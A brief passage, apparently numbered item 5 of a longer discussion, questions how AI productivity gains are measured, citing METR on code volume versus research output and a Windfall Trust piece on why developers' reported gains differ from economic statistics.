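5. *Measured by which output?* METR (2026) notes that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Even an accurate estimate of time saved can include work that nobody would have done without AI. Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents* suggests that such work may help explain why individual developers report large gains while economic statistics show little effect.
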